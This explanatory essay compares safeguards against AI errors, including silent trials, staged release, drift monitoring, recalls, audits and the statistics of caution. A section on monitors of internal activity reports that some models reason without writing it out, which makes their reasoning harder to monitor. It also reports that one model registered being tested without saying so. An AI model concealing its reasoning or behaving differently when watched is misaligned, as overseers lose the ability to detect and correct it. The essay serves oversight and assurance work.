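Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend choosing safeguards for machine errors the way engineers choose them for other machinery, using failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a system can go wrong and, for each one, write down the cause, the sign that would reveal the failure and the control that would prevent it or limit the harm. This makes it harder to adopt a safeguard against one kind of error and assume that it covers the rest.

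### Asking again and declining to answer

Repeated querying guards against errors that vary from run to run. Software asks a model the same question several times, accepts the answer if the runs agree, and otherwise passes the case to a person.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It always gets 860 of them right and 40 wrong, and on the other 100 it is right 60 per cent of the time. If it answers each question once, it makes about 80 errors, 40 of them on the uncertain questions. Suppose instead that it answers each question three times, and a person takes over whenever the three answers differ. The model then settles only about 28 of the 100 uncertain questions, 22 correctly and 6 wrongly, and the person handles the other 72. That leaves 46 errors in 928 answers, so the model's error rate drops from 8 to 5 per cent. More runs could remove the 6 errors on uncertain questions,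 but the model would repeat the other 40 every time. Hägele and colleagues' experiments with averaging showed the same limit.

Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. That seems right, but a system that declined every case would be perfectly reliable by this standard. Buyers therefore need to know how many cases a system answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

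Developers of machine vision have used related checks for years. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists withholding the output when an input looks unlike the training data, calculating a result in more than one way, and checking whether the result is plausible. A car's vision system checks for pedestrians many times a second, so Burton wants developers to specify how many times in a row it can miss one before the car does something unsafe. If a detector missed one frame in 100 at random, it would miss five in a row only once in 10 billion tries. But if a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van, the detector may miss that person in every frame.

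No general rule obliges companies to query a model more than once, and each extra run costs money.

### Silent trials

Some programs learn a shortcut that works on their training data and fails elsewhere. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) collects medical examples. One program diagnosed hip fractures mainly from facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin influenced another program's judgements about melanoma. Such programs can pass their developers' tests if the test images come from the same source as the training images.

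In a silent trial, a hospital runs a program on its own patients as they arrive, hides the answers from the doctors, and later compares them with the patients' actual diagnoses. Jethro Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial in Toronto of a program that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. In development, the program had scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new patients it scored 0.50, but no doctor had relied on its answers. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the program scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

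Because the staff never see the answers, a silent trial can't show how they will respond to them. Petersen and colleagues describe a study of Sepsis Watch, a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Nurses did most of the work of fitting it into the hospital's routines, and its scores were awkward to pass on because they challenged the doctors' autonomy. Silent trials are also better suited to programs that give answers than to those that take actions. If an agent drafts an email that is never sent, the trial can't show what the reply would have been.

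Hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to run a silent trial. A trial delays any benefit from a good program, and somebody has to establish the right answer for every case.

### Staged release and rollback

Staged release guards against faults that an update introduces. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users, compares its errors with the old version's, and then extends the release or restores the old version. If an update causes a serious error in one case in 10,000 and the system handles a million cases a day, a full release would cause about 100 of these errors on the first day, while a release to 1 per cent of users would cause about one. There is a 37 per cent chance that the smaller release would cause none that day, so a developer who expanded it after a first day without serious errors could easily miss the fault.

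The comparison also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. A small group of users had seemed to like it in a trial, and OpenAI released it to everyone although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company restored the earlier version within days. The rollback worked well, but the trial had missed the problem because it measured what users liked, and users tend to like flattery.

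Rolling back an agent is harder than rolling back a chatbot. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent's later behaviour can depend on its saved task lists, its permissions and the changes it has already made in other systems. Restoring last week's version doesn't cancel an order that this week's version has placed. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a power to stop a system is unproven until somebody has used or tested it. The same is true of a power to roll it back. Software companies have long released updates in stages, mostly by choice, but they publish few figures on how many AI errors staged releases catch.

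### Monitoring for drift

A system that passed every test before release can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or customers start asking different questions. To detect such drift, somebody has to keep checking a sample of the system's answers and counting the wrong ones.

Suppose a system is known from long experience to get 2 per cent of cases wrong, and its owner wants to find out whether the rate has risen to 3 per cent. The usual choice is a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects a real rise of this size 80 per cent of the time. Those two percentages correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve, and the number of cases to check is:

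(1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,750

In 1,750 cases, the system would make 35 errors on average at the old rate and 52 or 53 at the new one. At the old rate, the count would fall between 24 and 46 about 95 per cent of the time, so 47 errors would raise the alarm.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 2 to 6 per cent takes only about 140 cases, but a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent takes nearly 18,000, although it is proportionally the same as the rise from 2 to 3. Burton points out that the lower the failure rate a developer aims for, the more exact the measurement has to be. Monitoring therefore finds gross failures quickly, but small deteriorations in a very good system may go unnoticed for a long time.

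The count restarts at zero with each new version, just as Koopman would reset the odometer for driverless cars. A clinic that checks 50 cases a week needs 35 weeks to reach 1,750. If the developer replaces the system every 13 weeks, the clinic will have checked only 650 cases of each version, and will have less than an even chance of noticing a rise to 3 per cent. It could combine the cases from all versions, but good results from the others might then obscure a bad version.

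The calculation also assumes that a long record has established the 2 per cent figure. If the clinic instead has to estimate both versions' error rates from equal samples, it needs about 3,800 cases of each.

Pan and colleagues say that evidence of a system's reliability expires when the model, the documents it draws on or the tools it uses change. In their hypothetical example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part seems to have failed by itself, so the system's owner has to check the final result as well as each part.

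Owners can reduce the work by keeping their checked cases and running every new version on them before release. Because the right answers are already known, a rerun may take only minutes. It can reveal errors that an update has introduced in those cases, but not changes in the patients or equipment since the cases were collected. Owners also have to avoid repeating the 5 per cent test after every batch, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential tests, which allow for repeated testing.

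When Petersen and colleagues reviewed medical device law in 2022, manufacturers in Europe and the United States already had to monitor their products after sale, but hardly any of the rules dealt specifically with machine learning. The EU's AI Act adds a requirement for a monitoring plan for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on these plans among the documents the European Commission must publish, and shows that the requirements for many high-risk systems have been delayed from August 2026 to December 2027.

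### Monitors that read internal activity

Counting wrong answers works only if people can recognise them. An agent might break a rule while its report and written reasoning show no sign of it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how effective they are. Some of the most useful techniques may also become less effective as AI develops.

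Reading a model's written reasoning may be one of those. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has therefore been developing monitors that examine activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

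*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list closely matches the original, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly.

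But nothing in the training directly rewards true descriptions, so a description could contain a false detail without making the rebuilt list worse. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations suggested that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. In another test, on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, AI agents investigated more successfully with the translations than without them. That is fairly good evidence that the method can help an investigator who already suspects something, but a monitor has to find rare problems in a huge amount of ordinary work.

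Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches nine out of ten dangerous actions but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. In a million actions, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A company could review all these alerts, but stopping an agent at each one would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

In his statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that such tools form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily apply them to a model whose internal activity they can't see.

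Restricting what an agent can do is a more dependable first defence. Pan and colleagues suggest writing an agent's instructions as carefully as those for a junior employee, but giving it no more access than an untrusted program would get. A separate check that the agent can't switch off would block forbidden actions, whatever the agent's reasoning looked like.

### Approved plans for updating medical AI

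In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement protects patients from careless updates, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave an outdated program in use. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

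The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A company that sells a program for reading mammograms might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of machine. It would commit in advance to a set of test images and to the results the new version must achieve. If the new version fell short, the company couldn't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as a new use for the program, would normally need its own review.

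The protocol protects only against the errors it measures. A plan that limited only missed cancers would allow an update that raised more false alarms, as later releases of the mammography program Transpara seemed to do.

These plans are more specific than what the FDA first proposed. Petersen and colleagues noted that the early proposal told manufacturers to follow "good machine learning practices" without explaining what those were. The FDA later published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators. Manufacturers don't have to submit a plan, but they must follow it once the FDA has approved it. There seems to be no published comparison of how often devices with and without such plans go wrong, so the main argument for them is that it is better to agree on a test before seeing its results.

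### Incident reports and recalls

A fault that each hospital sees only once may look like bad luck until somebody compares the reports. Pilots report incidents too, but a report about one copy of a program is also evidence about every other copy. A report can also prompt checks of different programs, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic.

In the European Union, *Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* in 2025, the duty was due to start in August 2026.

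Probably few companies have to comply with Article 73 yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its starting date doesn't seem to have moved. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the duty probably applies to hardly anyone. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. In August 2026 it still listed the guidance on reporting incidents as a draft.

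A separate part of the Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and has required them to report serious incidents since August 2025.

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws mainly cover catastrophes. California's requires a developer to report losing control of a model if this causes a death, but doesn't require a hospital to report that its chatbot suggested the wrong dose.

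Incident reports can help identify what causes errors, but they are a poor measure of how common errors are. Petersen and colleagues note that by 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 1,200 reports of harm or near misses. Pan and colleagues object that such collections rarely record how much people used each system. A program with 30 reports from a million uses has a lower rate of reports than one with 12 from 10,000, but a list of incidents would make the first look worse. Pan and colleagues want reports to include the number of miles driven, hours worked or calls to other software. Until reports include these figures, they use them only to classify causes.

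Once a fault is known, a recall can correct it in every copy. US law requires carmakers to recall vehicles with dangerous defects, including software defects, and the FDA can order recalls of medical devices. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars to make them stay where they were after a similar collision instead of pulling over.

A recall can also fail to fix the fault, as Waymo's recall over school buses did. Pan and colleagues would treat each correction as a repair and have someone measure its effect. Because the repair creates a new version, the owner also has to restart the count of ordinary errors. Chatbots generally have no comparable recall system, although developers can withdraw or replace models that run on their own computers.

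### Outside audits

Developers may overlook faults in their own systems or have reasons to play them down. An outside auditor, who did not build the system, examines the developer's tests, records and decisions. Until recently, most AI companies could decide whether to allow such audits.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and publish a timetable for technical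 controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, and none of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could keep its promise just by signing a contract by the end of the year.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for such promises. A company should name the person responsible for a decision, give a date, publish a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop the system. The December commitments include dates. The standards due in January could add numbers, but nothing on the list would let an auditor stop a release.

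Independence is also a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the company neither pays nor controls, whereas these auditors will work for the companies that hire them. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets out what those auditors must examine, and investors can sue them if they do it badly.

Anthropic has promised auditors more access than the accord requires. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. This could solve the problem of outside testers seeing a model only briefly, though Anthropic would still decide how to act on their findings.

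There are no results yet from audits under the accord. The number of problems auditors report will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the company is safe or that the auditor was careless. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions a company changed after someone challenged them. Auditors could also test themselves by looking for faults that someone else has planted, as researchers do with models trained to misbehave.

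### The safeguards compared

The legal position is that of December 2026.

| Safeguard | Failure mode | Legal status | Evidence that it catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated querying and abstention | Answers that vary from run to run | Voluntary | Good for varying errors; no help with errors the model always repeats |
| Silent trial | Shortcuts and unfamiliar patients or equipment | Usually the hospital's choice | Convincing individual cases, few comparisons |
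| Staged release and rollback | Faults that an update introduces | Mostly voluntary | Long use in software, few published figures for AI |
| Monitoring for drift | An error rate that rises after release | Required for medical devices; EU rules for other high-risk systems mostly from December 2027 | Strong in theory; in practice limited by the number of checked cases |
| Monitors of internal activity | Misbehaviour that a model's output doesn't reveal | Voluntary | Promising in tests, not yet reliable enough as a primary defence |
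| Approved update plans | Careless or overdue updates to medical AI | Optional in the US, binding once approved | Little or none on patients' outcomes |
| Incident reporting | Rare faults that recur in different places | In force in California; New York due in January 2027; EU duty in force for the most powerful general-purpose models, mostly delayed for high-risk systems | Good for finding causes, poor for measuring rates |
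| Recall of every copy | One fault shared by a whole fleet | Required for dangerous defects in US cars; the FDA can order it for medical devices | Reaches all copies quickly, but the correction may fail |
| Outside audit | Faults that a developer overlooks or plays down | Voluntary commitment by six US companies | No results yet under the accord |

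## How much extra caution the gap justifies

How strict people should be with a machine depends on the share of errors that safeguards catch, both the machine's errors and those of the person it would replace. Write *e* for the raw error rate and *q* for the share of errors that checks catch. The residual error rate is *e* × (1 − *q*), so a machine matches a person when

e(machine) × (1 − q(machine)) = e(person) × (1 − q(person))

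Suppose a person gets 5 per cent of cases wrong and checks catch 60 per cent of those errors, which leaves 2 per cent. A machine with no working safeguard can get only 2 per cent wrong to match that. If checks also catch 60 per cent of the machine's errors, it can get 5 per cent wrong. A machine that gets 3 per cent wrong matches the person when checks catch a third of its errors.

A hospital could therefore insist that an unchecked machine make less than half as many raw errors as a doctor without being unfair to the machine, because the same number of mistakes would reach patients. The table gives the highest raw error rate at which a machine matches a person who gets 5 per cent of cases wrong:

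| Checks on the person catch | Checks on the machine catch none | A third | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| A third | 3.3% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.25% |

The first row fits driving, where nobody checks the person's decisions either. If checks catch a third of the person's errors, about the share the second Dutch radiologist caught, an unchecked machine needs an error rate of 3.3 per cent to match the checked person. A hospital that has never measured how well its checks on doctors work can't tell which row applies to it.

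The formula also leaves out correct answers that reviewers overturn. If a machine gets 3 per cent of answers wrong, and a reviewer catches a third of those errors but overturns 1 per cent of the correct answers, 2.97 per cent of the answers are wrong after review.

### Serious errors

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose that, after checking, a person's work on 10,000 cases still contains 200 errors, two of them serious, and a machine's contains 150, four of them serious. If one serious error is as bad as 26 minor ones, each total is equivalent to 250 minor errors. If a serious error is worse than that, the person is the better choice. A ratio of 26 might be about right for invoices, but it is far too low for a hospital where a minor error is a misspelled name and a serious one kills somebody.

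Some people also give more weight to harm that a decision causes than to harm it fails to prevent. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, accuse the FDA of doing this when it decides whether to approve drugs. If a death from a drug counts one and a half times as much as a death the drug prevents, a drug that saves 15 per cent of patients and kills 10 per cent breaks even. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would count both kinds of death equally and approve it.

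Alan Randall, in *Ambiguity, learning opportunities and risk-neutral regulation*, defends the public's preference for safer treatments, partly because people feel more responsible for harm that follows from something they chose to do. Someone who gave a machine's errors the same extra weight would want it to leave 1.3 per cent of cases wrong instead of 2. That is a reason for strictness, but it would apply equally if machines had excellent safeguards.

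### One fault at a thousand sites

Two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose 1,000 clinics use a program, and each has a 1 per cent chance of an error on a given day. If the errors are independent, an average of 10 clinics are affected each day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. On most days the number is between 7 and 13. Now suppose all the clinics share one fault, which has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each day. The average is still 10, but on 99 days in 100 nothing happens and on the other day all 1,000 clinics fail. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

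Independent errors and a shared fault often differ in expected harm because the sites rely on each other, so the harm from each error depends on how many others happen that day. If neighbouring clinics can take in the patients of up to 30 that have failed, independent failures would practically never exceed that limit. The shared fault would leave 970 clinics without cover on one day in 100, an average of 9.7 a day.

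Even a small correlation between clinics' errors, 0.1 for each pair, raises the standard deviation to about 32.

No single clinic would notice this, since each sees a 1 per cent error rate either way. Kleinberg and Raghavan described the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds that institutions lose the benefit of having many decision-makers when they all use the same model.

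Using models from several providers may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested trading agents built on language models in simulated financial markets. When the agents received adversarial information, they produced five to seven times the error of a baseline with only random noise, because they failed together. Adding more models from more providers did not address the main cause. The paper recommends that regulators audit how strongly models' errors correlate across a market, as they already monitor banks' shared exposures.

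*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that worries about using one algorithm for all decisions are overdone. It questions whether the practice makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and it treats the remaining objections as real but not decisive. The case for extra caution is strongest where many sites would fail before anyone could correct the shared fault, and where those sites serve as one another's backup.

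### What a clean record shows

Serious errors may be so rare that a system has never made one. When keyhole surgery became popular, surgeons began reporting series of operations without a single death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short BMJ article, reminded them that a death could still happen.

If a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of *n* independent cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper 95 per cent bound on the error rate, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cases, meaning cases without a serious error, the bound is 0.1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 clean cases. A system that handles a million cases a year could have a record of 3,000 clean cases and still make 1,000 serious errors in its first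 year.

The machine could also make no errors, because the bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, although it can make those effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". A hospital would make this mistake if it compared a machine's upper bound with its doctors' average rate.

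The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of studies that report no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

The cases also have to include whatever triggers the error. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that 100 million miles of driving data will miss many of the hazards that each occur once in 100 million miles. Suppose there are 50 such hazards. Each has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the data, so about 18 will be absent. The developer will not have prepared for those 18, which together occur roughly once every 5 million miles.

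### When a new version voids the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows tests to support a claim about a system's reliability only if they used the same version of the software. Taken literally, this would require a developer to restart testing after correcting a spelling mistake on a screen.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests a more practical distinction, between small and significant software updates. If a car has a simple, separate safety system that stops it when something goes wrong, and that system prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant through small updates to its driving software. But after a significant update, such as a new software architecture or a thoroughly retrained component, the paper treats the failure rates before and after as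 two different unknowns. By that reasoning, a diagnostic program's 3,000 clean cases stop being direct evidence once it is retrained, because retraining can change its answer on any case. Evidence about a separate check that blocks impossible doses would still apply if the check and the kinds of errors reaching it stayed the same.

Safety evidence can still be useful after conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work out how useful it is for an unchanged car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter and, for each season, 80 per cent confidence that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. They then calculate how confident an assessor can be, on the most pessimistic reading of those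 assumptions, that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the result is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as another 120 summer scenarios would. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving hardly helps, because the result is limited by the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

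They leave software updates to future work, but the same doubt would apply. A developer who wants to count an old version's record toward a new one needs some reason to think the new version is no worse on serious errors in particular.

### The cost of waiting

Collecting this evidence takes time, and waiting does harm if the machine is better. Suppose a machine would leave 1.5 per cent of cases wrong after checks and the people now doing the work leave 2 per cent. With 100,000 cases a year, each month of delay causes about 42 extra errors. RAND did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars, counting deaths instead of errors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, "leads in no direction at all", since it forbids inaction as well as action.

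Drug approval shows the trade-off. In the 1970s and 1980s, many drugs reached British patients before American ones. The FDA then cut its median review time for priority drugs from 14 months in 1993 to about six in 2003. Randall cites evidence that faster approval came with a modest rise in adverse reactions. Slow review also missed some risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that of 548 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later acquired the agency's most serious warning label and 16 left the market.

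Waiting is easier to justify when it produces information. A hospital might reasonably accept 500 extra errors to spend a year testing a program on its own patients, but probably not to spend a year waiting for somebody else to invent a safeguard.

### Not knowing how many errors the checks catch

The hardest number to obtain is often *q* for the machine. A silent trial can't measure it because staff never see the program's answers. Suppose a program gets 3 per cent of cases wrong, and a hospital thinks it equally likely that its checks will catch two thirds of those errors or none. The residual rate will be either 1 or 3 per cent, averaging 2 per cent, the same as for the person in the first example. Someone who cares only about the expected number of errors would have no preference between the program and the person.

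Many people would still choose the person. Economists use the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty about a probability, and the best-known evidence that people dislike it comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities explains both. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

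The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes several rules that permit such choices. The most cautious one judges each option by its worst expected result, so the program counts as leaving 3 per cent of cases wrong and the hospital rejects it. A milder rule, which Ellsberg proposed, averages the best estimate and the worst case, weighting the estimate by the decision-maker's confidence in it. With 60 per cent confidence, the program counts as leaving 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 per cent of cases wrong. To match the person, it would need a raw error rate of 2.5 per cent instead of 3, a reduction of half a point to make up for not knowing *q*.

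But the hospital may not know *q* for the doctor either. If its checks might catch as few as a third of the doctor's errors, the doctor's worst case is 3.3 per cent, which is worse than the program's, so the most cautious rule would favour the program. People tend to assume they know how well familiar safeguards work, which is hard to defend after the trials of duty hours and checklists.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether disliking ambiguity is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that it leads to absurd behaviour over time, such as letting money already spent influence a decision or turning down free information. A hospital would be doing the latter if it refused to measure *q* for fear of what it might learn. They think people acquire the habit in situations where an opponent can manipulate the odds, where it is sensible,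 and then apply it where nobody can. It would be sensible for a hospital too if a vendor had chosen which results to publish, or if attackers were looking for errors that the checks would miss.

The economist Klaus Nehring answers that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. For a hospital, that could mean choosing an arrangement that works tolerably well whether *q* is high or low, such as using the program only where a mistake is easy to reverse.

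Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further and argue that regulators should prefer the uncertain option when they can learn from it. In their example, a patient needs treatment in each of two periods. One treatment is known to work half the time. The other might have any success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely. A patient who starts with the uncertain treatment and switches only if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, compared with 1 from using the first treatment twice.

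The hospital can do the same. It can use the program for a year, measure the results, and keep the program if it leaves 1 per cent of cases wrong or go back to people if it leaves 3 per cent wrong. Over two years with 100,000 cases each, the hospital can expect 3,500 errors instead of the 4,000 that people would leave, but it will have 5,000 if the program's error rate turns out to be 3 per cent. It can reduce that risk by giving the program only a tenth of the cases in the first year. The expected total is still 3,500, because 10,000 cases are easily enough to tell 1 per cent from 3, but the worse outcome is now only 100 errors more than people would leave, instead of 1,000 more.

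This supports Randall's reply to Viscusi and Zeckhauser that the learning is valuable but the ambiguity isn't. He gives the example of a farmer who pays a penalty for ploughing past a hidden boundary in a field. What the farmer learns this year is useful next year if the boundary stays put, but much less of it is useful if the boundary moves every season. A program that its developer keeps replacing is closer to the moving boundary. The size of the penalty matters as well. If it is severe enough, the best choice may be to take no risk at all, as for someone who is paid for every blindfolded step towards a cliff.

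Uncertainty about *q* is therefore a good reason to start small and measure, but a weak reason for a permanently stricter standard. An assessor who adds a margin for it should add it only once. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency sometimes used a pessimistic value, the 95th percentile, for each of several quantities and then multiplied them. The resulting risk estimate was beyond the 99th percentile of the plausible range. Anyone who assumes the worst case for a machine's raw error rate, its checks and the severity of its mistakes will reject nearly every machine, including many that would have done less harm than people.

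### When to relax the caution

A hospital or company has good grounds to drop its extra caution towards a machine, for a particular task, once it can show the following:

1. After checks, and counting the errors that the checks introduce, the machine leaves no more errors than the people it would replace, weighted by severity.
2. There are enough clean cases to keep the upper bound on serious errors below a level agreed in advance.
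3. The organisation could cope if every copy failed on the same day, and has practised switching back.
4. The evidence comes from the current version, or there is a specific reason to think that the new one is no worse.
5. Somebody keeps counting errors and has the authority to stop the machine, even though small changes take many cases to detect.

People can start using the machine before they have all five. Koopman and Wagner would let a developer release a car with less certainty about its safety than engineers traditionally demand, provided testing gives good reason to expect it to be safe and the developer investigates every near miss afterwards. They would not let the developer set a low standard at the start and rely on later updates to fix the faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method,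 in which each stage of a release depends on how much confidence the earlier stages have provided.

The rule of three can guide how fast to expand. After *n* clean cases, the serious-error rate is probably below 3/*n*, so another *n* cases should bring no more than about three serious errors on average. A company that starts from 3,000 clean cases and doubles the total at each stage would pass a million in nine stages if it met no serious errors. A shared fault could still make the next stage much worse than this estimate, and after thoroughly retraining the system, the company would have to start again from near the beginning.

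Where a single error would be catastrophic, operating experience alone cannot justify relaxing caution. To show by operation alone that a reactor's control software fails less than once in a million years, an operator would need three million reactor-years without a failure. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reliability targets will always be too high to verify in practice. In those cases, engineers can relax caution only if they find another kind of evidence, such as a proof that a separate, simpler system will shut the reactor down whatever the software does.
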